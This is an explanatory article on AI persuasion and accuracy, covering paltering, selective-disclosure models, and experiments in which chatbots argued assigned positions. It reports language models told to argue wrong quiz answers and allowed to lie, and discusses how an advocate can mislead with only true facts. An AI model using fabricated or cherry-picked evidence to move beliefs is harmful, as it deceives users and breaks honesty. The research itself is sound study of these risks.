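# How the evidence behind a position affects how persuasive an AI can be while staying accurate

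## Accurate claims and well-supported positions

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, to change what people believe. Researchers measure how far beliefs move, and many also check how much of what the chatbot said was true. A chatbot's ability to be very convincing while staying accurate may depend on the position it argues for. An advocate has plenty of true things to say for a conclusion that the evidence supports, but fewer for one with weak support, and must then either make claims up or carefully select true ones.

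Carefully chosen facts can persuade people to support a poorly supported position. In 1997 Nathan Zohner, a 14-year-old in Idaho, gave 50 fellow students a report on the dangers of water, which it called dihydrogen monoxide. The report accurately described how the chemical rusts metal and causes severe burns (scalds), according to Mental Floss' *The 14-Year-Old Who Convinced People to Ban Dihydrogen Monoxide*. The warning text in CSUN's *Ban Dihydrogen Monoxide!*, a university web page about the hoax, adds that the chemical kills uncounted thousands of people a year, mostly through "accidental inhalation", which means drowning. Forty-three of the 50 students voted for a ban, according to IFLScience's *How a 14 year old boy convinced his class to ban dihydrogen monoxide*.

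The *position* is the conclusion a persuader has to argue for, in Zohner's case that the chemical is dangerous enough to ban. *Claim-level accuracy* is the share of the persuader's individual factual claims that are true, or their average score when a fact-checker rates each one for truth. *Position-level support* is how strongly the relevant evidence as a whole favours the position. Zohner's list of dangers had high claim-level accuracy, since a fact-checker would pass every item on it, but the position had almost no support.

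Psychologists use the term *paltering* for actively misleading someone with statements that are each true. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, distinguish it from lying by omission, which is passively leaving out a fact, and from lying by commission, which is stating a falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, draw a similar distinction for chatbots between the "local" truth of each claim and the "global" truth of the conclusion. They suggest that the two may correspond only weakly.

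The tobacco industry's history shows why the definition of support refers to "all the relevant evidence". In 1954 the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates this strategy. In the model, scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Because results vary by chance, some properly conducted trials make the familiar treatment look better. A propagandist passes those trials to policy makers, who also hear directly from some of the scientists and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Across many settings of the model, the scientists converge on the truth while the policy makers become nearly certain of the falsehood, although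 nobody has faked or suppressed a result. The model lets policy makers count a trial twice if it reaches them by both routes, which helps the propagandist. Even so, nobody can judge how well supported a position is from only the evidence its advocate presents.

### How a persuasion experiment works

In the usual design, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot instructed to move them toward a particular position, and then rate the statement again. A control group gives the same ratings without a persuasive conversation, because people's answers can change between ratings even when nobody has argued with them. The *persuasion effect* is how far the chatbot moves people's stated belief toward the position, in points on that scale. If the group that talked to the chatbot finishes at an average of 59 and the control group at 50, the effect is 9 points.

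Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments of this type, with almost 77,000 adults in the UK. They calculated the persuasion effect from the ratings given after the conversation, and used the earlier ratings only to make the estimate more precise. Some teams leave out the control group. Costello and colleagues did so because earlier studies had found almost no change in people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot arguing for a theory or one arguing against it, and compared how far each chatbot moved participants' beliefs toward its side. Randomly assigning both sides makes it possible to test for a *truth advantage*, a larger persuasion effect when the assigned position is true than when it is false.

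Language models now do most of the fact-checking. One model splits the transcript into checkable statements, and another searches the web and scores each one's accuracy from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims this way. To test the scores, they had two professional fact-checkers rate 198 of the chatbots' messages by hand. The human and machine accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84, which is good agreement, but all 198 messages came from one model, an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

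Accuracy figures from different studies are hard to compare. Hackenburg and colleagues count a claim as accurate if it scores above 50, whereas Costello and colleagues call a claim explicitly false if it scores below 40, so a claim scoring 45 is inaccurate in the first study but not explicitly false in the second. The figures also depend on which claims are scored. Costello and colleagues found about 35 claims in an average conversation, but only about a dozen remained after they excluded value judgements, vague generalities and similar claims. Whichever thresholds and claims a team chooses, the score covers only what the chatbot wrote, so leaving out a fact doesn't lower it.

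A researcher can plot each version of a chatbot on a chart, with persuasion on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A version is one combination of model, training and prompt (the written instructions the model works from). The *persuasion–accuracy frontier* is the upper edge of the plotted points, which shows the highest claim-level accuracy a persuader can reach at each size of persuasion effect. A version below the frontier is making avoidable errors, because another version could be just as persuasive and more accurate.

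Across hundreds of British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models, prompts and training methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This is an average trend over many positions for the versions they tested, so it doesn't show the most persuasive a chatbot could be at a given level of accuracy when arguing for any one position.

Averaging across positions can hide the effect of support. If a model argues for a hundred positions, some well supported and some hopeless, the average curve may not describe any of them. The frontier could be nearly flat for the well-supported positions and drop steeply for the others.

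### Four kinds of position

What support means, and how well anyone can measure it, varies with the position.

The simplest case is a position known to be true or false, such as an answer to a quiz question. The answer key shows which it is, so support for the position is as high or as low as it can be. The only complication is that the listener hasn't seen the key.

Many other positions have no answer key, but the evidence *strongly favours or disfavours* them. Examples are that smoking causes lung cancer and that the Moon landings were faked. For these positions, support means roughly the probability that an impartial, well-informed person would assign after considering all the evidence. Researchers can estimate it from expert consensus, or by fact-checking the conclusion in the same way as the claims. Costello and colleagues fact-checked the conspiracy theories their participants had named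 and found 91% false and 2% true. The small remainder matters because some conspiracies really happened.

On some positions, the evidence is mixed. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* describes trying to work out whether minimum wages help the poor. A meta-analysis of 64 studies found no negative effects, but a systematic review of more than 100 found strong ones. Almost 80% of economists in one survey thought minimum wages were good, while 73% in another thought they were bad. An honest score for support would be near the middle of the scale, with a wide margin of error. Yet an advocate on either side can cite a real review and a real survey without saying anything inaccurate.

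Finally, some positions depend on values. For the claim that a country should abolish the death penalty, evidence bears on whether executions deter murder and how often courts convict the innocent, but it can't settle whether the state may kill a guilty person. One can score the support for the position's factual premises and ask whether the conclusion follows from them for someone who holds a stated set of values, but it would be a mistake to give the whole position a truth score. Most policy questions depend partly on values. Even the ban on dihydrogen monoxide does, though hardly anyone's values would favour it once they knew the substance was water.

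A *contested position* is one that informed people disagree about, because the evidence is mixed or because the position rests partly on values. "Minimum wages reduce employment" is a factual position with mixed evidence, while "minimum wages are good policy" also depends on a judgement about whose gains should count for more. The boundaries between the four kinds of position are rough.

### Two opposed expectations

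Researchers widely agree that chatbots persuade largely by supplying information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether the persuader was a human or an AI, and that an AI limited in how much it could write was about as persuasive as the humans. Researchers disagree about whether the information needs to be true.

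In the 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Alexander argues that logical debate is an asymmetric weapon, stronger in the hands of whoever is right, because that side can present better evidence and cite more experts. Violence is a "symmetric weapon", which works equally well for either side. Alexander puts rhetoric and documentaries in the same class as violence, since a health institute can film a moving story about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If logical debate also favors the side that is right when a chatbot is arguing, the experiments should find chatbots more persuasive when they argue for true positions, and staying accurate should make them only slightly less persuasive when the position is a good one.

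However, Alexander limited this asymmetry to an ideal debate, in which both people have chosen to take part, respect each other, stick to the subject and are open to changing their minds, with no audience to impress. A conversation with a chatbot in an online study is private and mostly stays on topic, but the chatbot is instructed to win and won't change sides however good the participant's argument is. The conditions in these experiments therefore favour the truth much less than those Alexander described.

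The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, reached a similar conclusion from experiments in December 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues had tested eight ways of prompting a chatbot, several of them from the psychology of persuasion, and the most effective was to tell it to give facts and evidence. Tailoring the message to the individual added little. Stafford takes this as good news about human rationality, because it means language models have no secret technique and change minds as people do, by giving reasons. Stafford also considers the possibility of an arms race in which each side hunts for facts that suit it and fabricates them when it can't find any, but answers that persuasion depends on trust, and people will stop trusting models that prove unreliable. Books full of lies, Stafford points out, have existed for thousands of years without making everyone willing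 to believe anything. Stafford thinks that in the long run persuasion "has to work with the grain of reality".

That claim is about the long run, so a single conversation of roughly ten minutes can't test it. It also depends on people finding out they were misled. They may well find out about an invented statistic, but paltering involves no false statement to catch, so the correction Stafford counts on would come more slowly, if at all.

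The opposite expectation is that a persuader free to invent or select evidence can argue any position equally well. Costello and colleagues explained why this might be so before their own experiments. Listeners respond to claims that look factual and have little chance to check them mid-conversation, so a false position may persuade as well as a true one. It might even persuade better, because an advocate who may make things up can always build the most compelling case.

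Alexander also gives the best illustration of this view, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* on Slate Star Codex. As a young reader of pseudohistory, Alexander found Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* obviously correct, then the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander got out of this cycle by reading other pseudohistorians, whose theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted one another, so some of the convincing arguments had to be wrong. Alexander concludes that when false arguments sound as good as true ones, a person should ignore how convincing an argument is and keep the belief they started with.

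This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The odds that a position is true, after hearing a convincing case for it, are the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio:

P(convincing case | position true) ÷ P(convincing case | position false)

Suppose advocates can make a convincing case for 60% of true positions and 40% of false ones. The ratio of the two rates is 1.5, so a convincing case gives a listener some evidence that the position is true. If the rates were equal, the ratio would be 1 and the listener would learn nothing from being convinced. The ratio can also fall below 1. In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, Alexander argues that some truths are harder to defend than the opposing errors, at least in a short exchange. The example is a large pay raise for members of Congress. Alexander thinks it would cost each taxpayer about two dollars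 and repay itself many times over, but the proposal would lose badly to a one-line complaint about enriching millionaires.

The two expectations are less contradictory than they look, because they make different assumptions about what a persuader is allowed to do. A persuader who can invent evidence doesn't need a well-supported position. Support should start to matter under a *truth constraint*, an instruction or training penalty that requires the persuader to use only accurate claims. How much it matters would depend on how far selecting accurate claims can replace inventing false ones, and the tobacco pamphlet suggests that it can replace a lot.

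Experiments can test whether the evidence for a position changes the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness, so that staying accurate reduces persuasiveness only slightly for a well-supported position but greatly for a poorly supported one. They can also show what persuaders required to make only true claims do when assigned a poorly supported position. These persuaders might mislead with true statements, make a weak case, refuse, or end up arguing for the other side. It remains unclear whether evaluators should score only the accuracy of each claim or also how well the evidence supports the position.

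## A simple model of an advocate who may use only true evidence

Suppose 20 equally strong facts bear on a question with two possible answers, and each fact independently favours the true answer with probability 0.6. On average, 12 facts support the true answer and 8 support the false one. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how many facts bear on a typical question or how often they favour the false answer.

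The split varies by chance, so the true answer usually has more facts on its side, but not always. About 13% of the time the false answer has more, and an impartial person who saw all 20 facts would lean the wrong way.

Now give each answer an advocate, who makes k factual claims in its favour. Assume that persuasion grows with k, which fits the finding that conversations dense with claims persuade the most, and that listeners find an invented claim as convincing as a real one. Call the number of true facts on the advocate's side S. The most accurate way to make k claims is to use real facts until they run out and only then start inventing. Up to S claims, everything the advocate says is true. Beyond that, only S of the k claims are true. The highest possible accuracy is therefore

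accuracy = min(1, S/k)

which means 100% or S divided by k, whichever is smaller. This is the model's persuasion–accuracy frontier. The last column of the table pools the two sides, for a set of positions of which half are true.

| Claims made (k) | True side (S = 12) | False side (S = 8) | Pooled, half true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
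| 16 | 75% | 50% | 63% |

Support makes no difference to accuracy when an advocate makes eight claims or fewer, because both sides have that many true facts. At 12 claims, the true side is 33 points more accurate. An experiment with brief messages could therefore find no difference in accuracy between true and false positions, while one with longer messages on the same topics could find a large difference. The gap narrows to 25 points at 16 claims, because the four extra claims that the false side has to invent are a smaller share of the total.

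Pooled accuracy depends on what share of the positions are true. At 12 claims, the same persuader has a pooled accuracy of 97% if nine in ten positions are true and 70% if one in ten is. Two laboratories could therefore test the same chatbot on different lists of issues and publish quite different frontiers for it.

How much persuasion is possible at full accuracy is also a separate question from how fast accuracy falls after that. The true side can make 12 claims before it has to invent anything, and the false side can make 8. A ninth claim lowers the false side's accuracy by 11 points, while a thirteenth lowers the true side's by 8. But going from 16 claims to 17 lowers the true side's accuracy by 4.4 points and the false side's by only 2.9, because the false side's accuracy is already lower. A researcher who tested only persuaders that make many claims and compared slopes might conclude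 that good support makes the trade-off worse. Comparing the points where the two curves start to fall would be more informative.

### What a listener should make of silence

A more careful listener would weigh each claim as evidence instead of just counting claims, as the listener has done so far. A fact is 1.5 times as likely to favour an answer when that answer is true as when it is false (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so a listener who treats the facts as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each one. If the listener starts at 50%, the true side's 12 facts raise the odds to 130 to 1, or 99%. The false side's 8 facts raise them to about 26 to 1, or 96%, so the advocate for the false answer does almost as well without saying anything untrue.

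A suspicious listener, who knows that there were 20 facts, can judge much better. If the advocate mentions only 8, the other 12 presumably favour the other side, or the advocate would have used them. Eight facts for and 12 against give odds of about 1 to 5, so this listener ends up 16% confident in the advocate's position. With 12 for and 8 against, the listener ends up 84% confident. The truth advantage is 3 points with the trusting listener and 67 with the suspicious one, though the advocates say the same things to both.

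Economists worked out this reasoning for sellers who may hide information but can't lie about it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says it holds at least six, the buyer can conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer can conclude that the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to think this way does best by stating the exact number. Economists call this result *unravelling*. The seller with the fullest box is the first to gain by speaking up, followed by the seller with the next fullest, and so on down.

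*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman discloses everything. The proof requires a buyer who can tell when the salesman is withholding data. Milgrom mentioned the case of a buyer who can't check N, but left it for others to study.

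Milgrom analysed a buyer who has room for only k of the N facts. The salesman reports the k most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. In the 20-fact model, a limit like this makes short arguments nearly uninformative. Suppose each advocate has time for exactly five facts. The true side almost always has at least five favourable facts, but the false side does too about 95% of the time. A listener who understands this should move from 50% to only 51% after hearing five true and favourable facts, whereas the trusting listener would move to 88%. In Milgrom's version the facts differ in strength, so the buyer still learns something from how strong the best ones are.

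Real listeners often fall short of this. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision maker may get all the information without hearing from a rival advocate if they are strategically sophisticated and know both the relevant variables and what the interested party wants. Without that sophistication or knowledge, even adding a rival isn't generally enough. In a simple laboratory game run by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of what the senders left out unless they got repeated feedback, which a person who has a single conversation with a chatbot doesn't get.

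That person also doesn't know how many facts there are. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models this kind of problem, with a sender who runs extra experiments in private and shows the receiver only some of the results. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) describes roughly what a sender should do when the receiver can't tell how much data there was. The sender should claim a state of affairs that may be better than the real one, then present a large body of evidence that looks as it would if the claim were true.

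The 20-fact model shows how well this could work. Suppose there are really 40 facts, of which 16 support the false answer and 24 support the true one. The advocate for the false answer accurately presents 12 facts for it and 8 against, so the presentation looks balanced. A complete and honest case for a true answer looks the same when there are only 20 facts, so a listener who believes there are 20 ends up 84% confident in the false answer.

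More evidence therefore makes the truth clearer to someone who sees all of it, but also gives an advocate of the false answer more to say. Someone who saw all 40 facts would be 96% sure of the true answer, compared with 84% for someone who saw all 20 in the first example. But the number of true facts favoring the false answer has also doubled, so its advocate can now make 16 claims without inventing any. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* similarly concludes that having more data helps the sender strategically, regardless of the data's value as information. A large language model can draw on far more material than most human advocates, so on a well-documented subject it may be able to argue for a false position at length using only true claims.

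### When a weak case backfires

The suspicious listener's fall from 50% to 16% matches a pattern psychologists have observed many times, in which weak arguments backfire. They call it the *weak evidence effect*. For instance, a prosecutor who calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence can leave a juror more inclined to think the defendant innocent.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested whether this happens because listeners expect advocates to lead with their best evidence. In their game, five sticks hidden from the judge measure between one and nine inches each. One contestant wins if the judge decides the average is over five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is under. Each contestant sees all the sticks and may show the judge one. The 723 participants first said which stick they thought a contestant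 would show, and then played the judge.

A contestant who argues for "longer" might show a six-inch stick. The stick is above the midpoint, so taken alone it supports the contestant. But if the sticks really were long, the contestant would probably have a better one to show. Among the 67% of participants who had expected contestants to show their strongest stick, such weak evidence lowered belief in the contestant's side to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. Belief among the other 33% stayed at 50.1.

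Barnett and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule. The listener compares how likely an advocate with this agenda would be to choose this evidence if the position were true and if it were false. In their simulations, a listener who is sure the advocate will show the best stick treats even an eight-inch stick as evidence against the advocate's position. The experiment measured people's expectations rather than assigning them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they were thinking. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) supports this reasoning by showing that weak favourable evidence can lower a perfectly rational observer's belief when the only bias is in what gets reported.

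If an AI system may use only true evidence, arguing for a poorly supported position could therefore make listeners less convinced of it. When the system has only a few weak facts and the listener expects its best case, it may do better to say nothing. However, participants in the stick game had an unusually easy task because they knew how many sticks there were, how long a stick could be and what each contestant wanted.

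### Persuading someone who knows what you are doing

An honest advocate may still be able to sway a suspicious listener by choosing what to investigate. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) describe a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The law requires the prosecutor to report everything the investigation finds, but the prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question.

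Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts only the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. That is 60% of all defendants (30% plus three sevenths of 70%). Half of them are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

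A fact-checker would find no errors in the prosecutor's reports, although half of the convictions are mistaken. The usual measure of persuasion, the change in average belief, would be zero, because the judge's belief in guilt is 50% in six cases out of ten and zero in the other four, which still averages 30%. There is even a truth advantage, since the judge's belief averages 50% for guilty defendants and 21% for innocent ones. The prosecutor gains because the judge has to make a yes-or-no decision, and the investigation brings as many cases as possible just up to the threshold for conviction.

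Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this theory to build a test in which one language model tries to change another's stance on claims from debate websites and similar sources. Stronger models persuaded more, and training by trial and error made even a small model with 3 billion parameters much more persuasive. Cheng and You describe this as influencing the listener by revealing information selectively, without deception. But the training reward depended only on how favourable the listener's response was, not on accuracy, so we can't tell from the improvement alone whether the small model learned to choose facts better or to make them up.

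### Where misleading true facts come from

The 20-fact model simply assumes that 40% of facts point the wrong way. In the tobacco simulation by Weatherall and colleagues, misleading results arise by chance, and it is possible to calculate how often. Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time, against 50% for the familiar one. A study misleads when fewer than half of its patients recover on the new treatment. For a study of n patients, where n is even, the probability of that is the sum

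P(x < n/2) = Σ C(n, i) × 0.55^i × 0.45^(n−i), for i from 0 to n/2 − 1

where x is the number of patients who recover and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i patients they are. With 10 patients, the sum comes to 26.2%, and another 23.4% of studies are exact ties. With 100 patients it falls to 13.5%, and with 1,000 to less than 0.1%. A bigger effect helps as well. If the new treatment worked 70% of the time, under 5% of the 10-patient studies would mislead.

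A truthful propagandist therefore has much more to cite when studies are small. Suppose scientists can treat 1,000 patients. If they run 100 studies of 10 patients, about 26 will point the wrong way, and those 26 will contain about 79 more failures than successes. If they run 10 studies of 100 patients, only one or two will point the wrong way, with about 8 more failures than successes. The full data are equally informative in both cases, with about 100 more successes than failures, but the small studies supply about ten times as much misleading evidence to someone who cites selectively.

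A propagandist who pays for research can also choose the size of each study. Weatherall and colleagues point out that someone with the money for 1,000 observations could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the failures. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, that would give about 450 genuine results, all showing it failing. Yet they found that sharing other people's results is cheaper and often more effective than producing one's own, especially when many scientists are working on a hard problem. If each policy maker can listen to only a fixed number of scientists, adding scientists to the field often makes the policy makers' beliefs worse, because the extra studies give the propagandist more to choose from.

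In each round, the scientists' evidence multiplies a policy maker's belief in the better treatment by a number above 1, on average, and the propagandist's evidence multiplies it by a number below 1. If the product of the two numbers is below 1, the policy maker drifts towards the wrong answer, and a long scientific debate makes things worse by giving the drift more time. If the product is above 1, the propagandist can only slow the policy maker's movement towards the right answer. In the simulations, a well-meaning journalist who always reports one study from each side also slows it.

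The policy makers in this model take the propagandist's studies at face value, without asking why they all point the same way. They also start out leaning towards the wrong answer, giving the right one a 25% probability on average. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy makers might adjust for filtered evidence, but leave that to future work. The model's results are therefore closer to the worst case than to what a wary audience would believe.

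### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula min(1, S/k) depends on several simplifications, and some of them matter more than others.

*Facts differ in strength.* Counting facts can badly misrepresent how well supported a position is. Suppose 19 of the 20 facts favour a position, each with the usual ratio of 1.5, but the last is 10,000 times as likely if the position is false as if it is true. Given all 20 facts, the position has an 18% probability of being true, yet its advocate can make 19 true claims for it. Dihydrogen monoxide is an extreme example, since one omitted fact, that the chemical is water, outweighs all the listed dangers. S measures how much an advocate can say. When a few facts are much stronger than the rest, that is only loosely related to how well the evidence supports the position.

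*Extra claims may add little.* For the trusting listener who starts at 50%, going from 8 claims to 12 raises belief only from 96% to 99%. The false side would have to lower its accuracy from 100% to 67% to gain those 3 points. If the listener starts at 1%, as many people would with an outlandish theory, 8 claims raise belief to 21% and 12 raise it to 57%. An advocate is therefore much more tempted to invent evidence when the position seems implausible to begin with.

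*Listeners can catch invented claims.* Suppose a listener has a 10% chance of spotting each invented claim and ignores the advocate after spotting one. The false side's best plan is then to invent one or two claims, which raises its expected effect from the equivalent of 8 claims to 8.1. The true side would lose by inventing even one. Both sides would therefore be highly accurate, and the better-supported side would be more persuasive. Weatherall and colleagues likewise judge fraud to be riskier and often less effective than selecting from real evidence. But if invented claims are more convincing than real ones because the advocate can tailor them, a persuader might invent evidence even for a true position and leave good facts unused. An actual chatbot may therefore fall well below the frontier.

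*Arguments about values don't run out.* Grossman distinguishes claims that a third party can check, such as the weight of a diamond, from a seller's promise that the product will "make the buyer happy". Fact-checkers leave out claims that can't be checked, so these don't count towards k or S. An advocate for a policy who runs short of facts can turn to fairness or liberty and keep persuading without lowering its measured accuracy. On questions that rest partly on values, a truth constraint may therefore reduce persuasiveness only a little, even when few facts support the position.

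Facts aren't independent, since one true fact can change what another appears to mean. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) studies a sender who can't falsify data but can choose which variables to reveal and what causal story to tell about them. A naive receiver accepts any story that fits the data, so a correlation is enough to convince them that one thing causes the other. A sophisticated receiver accepts a causal link only if the data rule out every other causal arrangement of the revealed variables.

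Their main example assumes that an MBA has no effect on earnings. Ability and social skills make people more likely both to get an MBA and to earn well, so MBAs and earnings are correlated. A sophisticated employee suspects that high earnings lead people to get MBAs. The business school then points out that job experience raises earnings but is unrelated to having an MBA. If high earnings led people to get the degree, experienced people would be more likely to have one, and they aren't. The employee therefore rules out that explanation and, from true evidence, wrongly concludes that the degree raises pay.

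The employer, who knows the degree doesn't raise pay, has a harder task. Telling the employee about ability isn't enough, because among equally able people, those with better social skills still tend to have both the degree and higher pay. The apparent link disappears only once the employer has revealed every common cause. Burkovskaya and Starkov show that a sender can often establish a causal link by revealing one or two well-chosen variables, whereas ruling one out requires revealing all the common causes. But if earnings really did cause people to take MBAs, no choice of variables could convince a sophisticated receiver that MBAs caused higher earnings.

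The sophisticated receiver considers only the variables that the sender has disclosed, and so is less careful than the name suggests. An employee who wondered about an unmentioned common cause wouldn't find the school's case conclusive. But if listeners do reason this way, true and false positions may need different numbers of claims, which the 20-fact model doesn't allow for. Someone arguing that a degree makes no difference may have plenty of true facts and still need more of them than they can present in a ten-minute conversation.

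## Quiz questions with known right and wrong answers

The 20-fact model assumed how many facts favour each side. Quiz questions are simpler, because an answer key shows which position is true, and researchers can assign an advocate the right or wrong answer at random. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments of this kind in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their 30 questions covered physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and each had two possible answers. One question was which way a helium balloon moves in a car accelerating forward (the answer is forward). They wanted hard questions, and participants in the first experiment got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

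Each participant answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The advisor was usually a language model, whose prompt gave it an answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, the advisor established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

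*Persuader success* is the share of conversations after which the participant chose the advisor's answer. *Confidence change* is the participant's movement on a scale from −100 (certain of the other answer) to +100 (certain of the advisor's), divided by two to make it comparable with other studies. Someone who starts out 20% confident in their own answer and ends up 70% confident in the advisor's has moved 90 points, from −20 to +70, which counts as 45. A person who is only 20% confident is close to guessing, so Jones and colleagues assumed that such a person would switch answers 40% of the time by chance. A success rate of 80% among these people is therefore only 40 points above that assumed rate.

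### When the right answer was easier to argue for

The table shows persuader success in conversations where the participant had started out disagreeing with the advisor.

| Experiment | Conversations | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Final, with AI | 76% | 82% |
| 1 and 2 | First, with AI | 84% | 57% |
| 3 | First four, with AI, no feedback | 81% | 48% |
| 3 | First four, one-line hint, no feedback | 25% | 32% |
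| 4 | Final, with AI | 78% | 63% |
| 4 | Final, with a human | 65% | 33% |

In experiment 1, 123 students talked to the February 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and learned the correct answer after each conversation. The final conversation was about a question the student felt very unsure of. GPT-4.5 was slightly more persuasive when arguing for wrong answers than for right ones, but a gap at least that big would turn up 46% of the time if truth made no difference (p = 0.46). The confidence scores also showed no advantage for the truth, shifting by an average of 29 points towards right answers and 37 towards wrong ones.

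Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. Again, GPT-4.5 was no more persuasive in the final conversation when it argued for the correct answer than when it argued for a wrong one. It succeeded about 89% of the time, which left little room for a difference, but the change in students' confidence had more room to vary and didn't differ either.

The results were quite different in the students' first conversations, which covered questions they had been very confident about and took place before the advisor had a track record. When Jones and colleagues pooled the first two experiments, GPT-4.5 succeeded 84% of the time with right answers and 57% with wrong ones. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the tests they had registered.

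In experiment 3, some of the 420 students had conversations, while others saw only a one-line hint that read "The correct answer is" followed by the advisor's answer. Among students who got no feedback, conversations showed a large truth advantage and hints showed none. However, each advisor argued for the right answer in either all four of the early conversations or none of them, so the advantage could come from truth or from track record. Truth is the more likely explanation, because without feedback the track record made no difference to the final conversation. But the gap in the first conversation was only 65% against 59%, and it grew from there. If truth alone were responsible, we would expect most of the gap to appear from the start.

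Experiment 4 is the best controlled of the four. The researchers recruited American adults online and had some talk to an August 2025 version of GPT-5 and others to another participant. The final question was one on which the participant was confident, and the researchers chose at random whether it was one the participant had answered correctly or incorrectly. Human advisors were about twice as successful with right answers as with wrong ones. GPT-5 was 15 points more successful with right answers, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The gap between the human and AI advantages wasn't significant (p = 0.27), so the experiment doesn't establish that truth helps an AI less than it helps a person.

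Bayes' rule converts these success rates into the probability that a convincing advisor was right. Half of the participants in experiment 4 began the final conversation with a wrong answer, so the advisor's answer had a 50% chance of being true. A participant who found GPT-5 convincing should have raised that to only about 55%, since 78 ÷ (78 + 63) is 0.55. The figure is 66% for a human advisor and 48% for GPT-4.5 in experiment 1, where being convinced was practically no evidence either way.

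### Why the listener's confidence matters

Jones and colleagues then combined the four experiments, keeping the 677 AI conversations in which the participant disagreed with the advisor and the track record didn't indicate whether the advisor was right this time. The AI succeeded in 81% of these conversations when its answer was right and 71% when it was wrong. Using a statistical model, they estimated that this gap grew with the participant's initial confidence, from about 1 point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%.

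Nearly all of this came from participants who started with the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's predicted success in talking them out of it fell from 82% to 60%. For participants who started with a wrong answer, predicted success fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range.

The obvious explanation is that people who know little about a question can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Someone who doesn't know how a helium balloon behaves will find a fluent argument for either answer plausible. But confidence doesn't guarantee knowledge, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Perhaps people who are confident and right usually have a reason that withstands the advisor's argument, while those who are confident and wrong are relying on an intuition that a good explanation can overturn.

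Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate at the start but no better at resisting persuasion, which fits this account badly. Those who said they enjoyed hard thinking did resist better. Willingness to work through an argument may therefore protect people as much as prior knowledge does. Jones and colleagues also measured confidence instead of assigning it, so the questions people felt sure about may have differed from the others in other ways.

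If the truth advantage depends on confidence, it will be missing from many important conversations. Only 21% of the initial answers were given with at least 90% confidence, and people mostly ask an AI about things they don't already know.

### What conversation adds

The hints in experiment 3 gave the same answers as the conversations but showed no truth advantage. If right answers were simply more plausible, the hints would have shown one too. Discussing the answer must therefore help right answers more than wrong ones, probably because the advisor has to give reasons, which the participant can check and question.

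In the sourdough question, for example, a starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and people are asked when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9, but many people say day 5. Day 5 is hard to defend, because a jar that was half full on day 5 would be full on day 6. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it abandoned that answer in 54% of the conversations. Over all four experiments, the AI advisors abandoned their answer in 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong one, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they argued for a right one.

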